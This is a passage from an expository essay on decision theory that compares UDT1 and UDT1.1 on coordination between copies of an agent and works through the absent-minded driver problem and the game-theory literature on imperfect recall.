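The copies now give S different inputs. A UDT1 agent that receives "1" considers what would follow if S returned A on that input, and what would follow if it returned B. Neither assumption determines what S returns on "2". If the agent thinks A and B are equally likely there, each of its options has an even chance of earning the pair $20, so the options tie. The agent that receives "2" faces the same tie. If both break it by taking the first option alphabetically, they both choose A and get nothing.

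Dai's remedy was UDT1.1, which chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for every mapping f that it might be carrying out, where M(f, E) is now the probability of the vector E if the agent follows f. It finds the best mapping without looking at its input and only then returns the output which that mapping gives for the input it received.

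| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

The two best mappings tie, but breaking the tie alphabetically is now harmless because both copies do the same calculation and pick the same mapping. Copy 1 therefore chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

McAllister replied that UDT1 doesn't have to fail. A designer could give the agent a mathematical intuition that assigns probability 1 to the other copy choosing B when the input is "1", and probability 1 to the other copy choosing A when the input is "2". Each copy would then choose correctly using the original algorithm.

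Nesov called this cheating, because one could prove in the same way that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice. McAllister answered with three general conditions. The intuition must predict with certainty what would follow from each output, predict correctly what follows from the output the agent actually returns, and predict correctly what would have happened if one copy's output had been different. Only two intuitions meet all three conditions in this game, and an agent using either one wins.

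Nesov objected to the first condition because the problem doesn't specify which of the two winning arrangements will occur, so a reasonable intuition should be uncertain. This seems to be the stronger point, since M is supposed to work out what programs do, and a designer who picks M's conclusions has already done that work. McAllister's example proves that UDT1's formula permits success, but it doesn't explain how an agent that starts out uncertain would come to coordinate with itself.

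Dai also asked whether the approach could handle agents with different preferences. Suppose two otherwise identical agents get nothing if they choose the same option. If they choose differently, one gets 5 and the other gets 4. Each would rather get 5, and Dai saw no principled way for them to decide. UDT1.1 doesn't settle this, because the two agents would rank the mappings differently.

In the vaccine problem, by contrast, the copies receive identical inputs. A mapping then has only one entry, so UDT1.1 gives the same answer as UDT1. Button C makes up for the missing numbers, because the same press has a different effect in each room. Without it, the copies can make their vaccines differ only by randomising, and each needs its own coin. If each presses A with probability q and B otherwise, the chance of success is

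0.5 + q(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 1/2, where it is 0.75. In the room-number game without the third button, the same strategy earns each player $50 on average instead of nothing. This is the sort of case that pengvado allowed for when he mentioned amnesia.

### The absent-minded driver

Randomising also helps in a well-known problem with only one person and no copying. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) credits the problem to the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver is on a road with two exits that look the same and, on reaching one, can't remember whether they have already passed the other. In a common version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

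A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. But a driver who continues with probability p at each exit can expect

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver has to toss a fresh coin at each exit, because tossing one coin at the start to decide between "always exit" and "always continue" can't be worth more than 1. UDT1 also recommends continuing with probability 2/3 if it can output a probability, because both exits supply the same input.

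The trouble starts if the driver reconsiders on reaching an exit. Under this plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on 2/3 of trips, so 3/5 of all the exits the driver comes to are first exits. Suppose the driver takes 3/5 as the probability of being at the first exit and looks for a better probability, q, to use at both. The expected result is

0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q),

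which is highest at q = 1/3. Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 averages only 1 per trip. The driver always knew that an exit would come, so it is strange that reaching one should be a reason to abandon the best plan.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies two ways of reasoning at the exit, alongside the plan that is best from the outset. The first combines CDT with "generalized thirding", which weights the exits by how often the driver reaches them. The driver still assigns a probability of 3/5 to being at the first exit, but considers changing the decision only at the present exit. Leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, given the plan for the second, and 1 at the second exit, for an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two options are equal, the driver has no reason to depart from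 the plan.

The second method combines EDT with "generalized double halving". The driver assumes that any change applies at both exits but gives no extra weight to trips that pass both. Every trip reaches an exit, so the value of q is still 4q − 3q², and 2/3 is still best. The bad recommendation of 1/3 comes from mixing the two methods, by assuming that a change applies at both exits while also giving extra weight to trips that reach the second.

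### Imperfect recall

Game theorists treat the driver's problem as one of imperfect recall. They group all the points at which a player has the same information into an information set. A player with perfect recall never forgets earlier information or actions. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) distinguishes ordinary forgetting from absentmindedness, in which a player can pass through the same information set twice on one path. A player who knows how many moves they have made can't be absentminded.

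The driver is absent-minded in this sense. We can model the vaccine copies the same way, as one player who visits a single information set twice. The numbered copies have a separate information set for each number, so they resemble a team whose members can't communicate. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that a team game can be written as an imperfect-recall problem without absentmindedness. It also describes the "agent form" of an imperfect-recall problem, which treats each information set as a separate player. A single agent can then have the coordination problems of a group, as UDT1 does with the numbered copies.

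Imperfect recall also changes what randomising can achieve. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) cites a 1953 theorem of Kuhn's, which implies that with perfect recall it makes no difference whether a player randomises over complete plans at the start or over actions along the way. It does make a difference to the forgetful driver, who gets at most 1 on average by randomising once at the start but can get 4/3 by randomising separately at each decision. According to *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025), a player's expected utility in these games is always a polynomial in the probabilities the player chooses. For the driver, it is 4p − 3p².

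This helps to explain the bad equilibrium in the vaccine problem. If each copy presses C with probability c and otherwise tosses a fair coin between A and B, their chance of success is 0.75 + 0.25c². The curve is flat at c = 0, so a small increase in c from there brings almost no gain, although c = 1 guarantees success. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that the equilibria based on CDT and thirding are exactly the points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Tossing a coin between A and B satisfies these conditions but isn't a maximum. It isn't an equilibrium under EDT and double halving, because a copy that considers switching to C assumes that the other copy would switch too.

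The same paper shows that finding an equilibrium that meets the EDT standard is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to work in every case. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to several players. There may then be no equilibrium of the usual kind, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.
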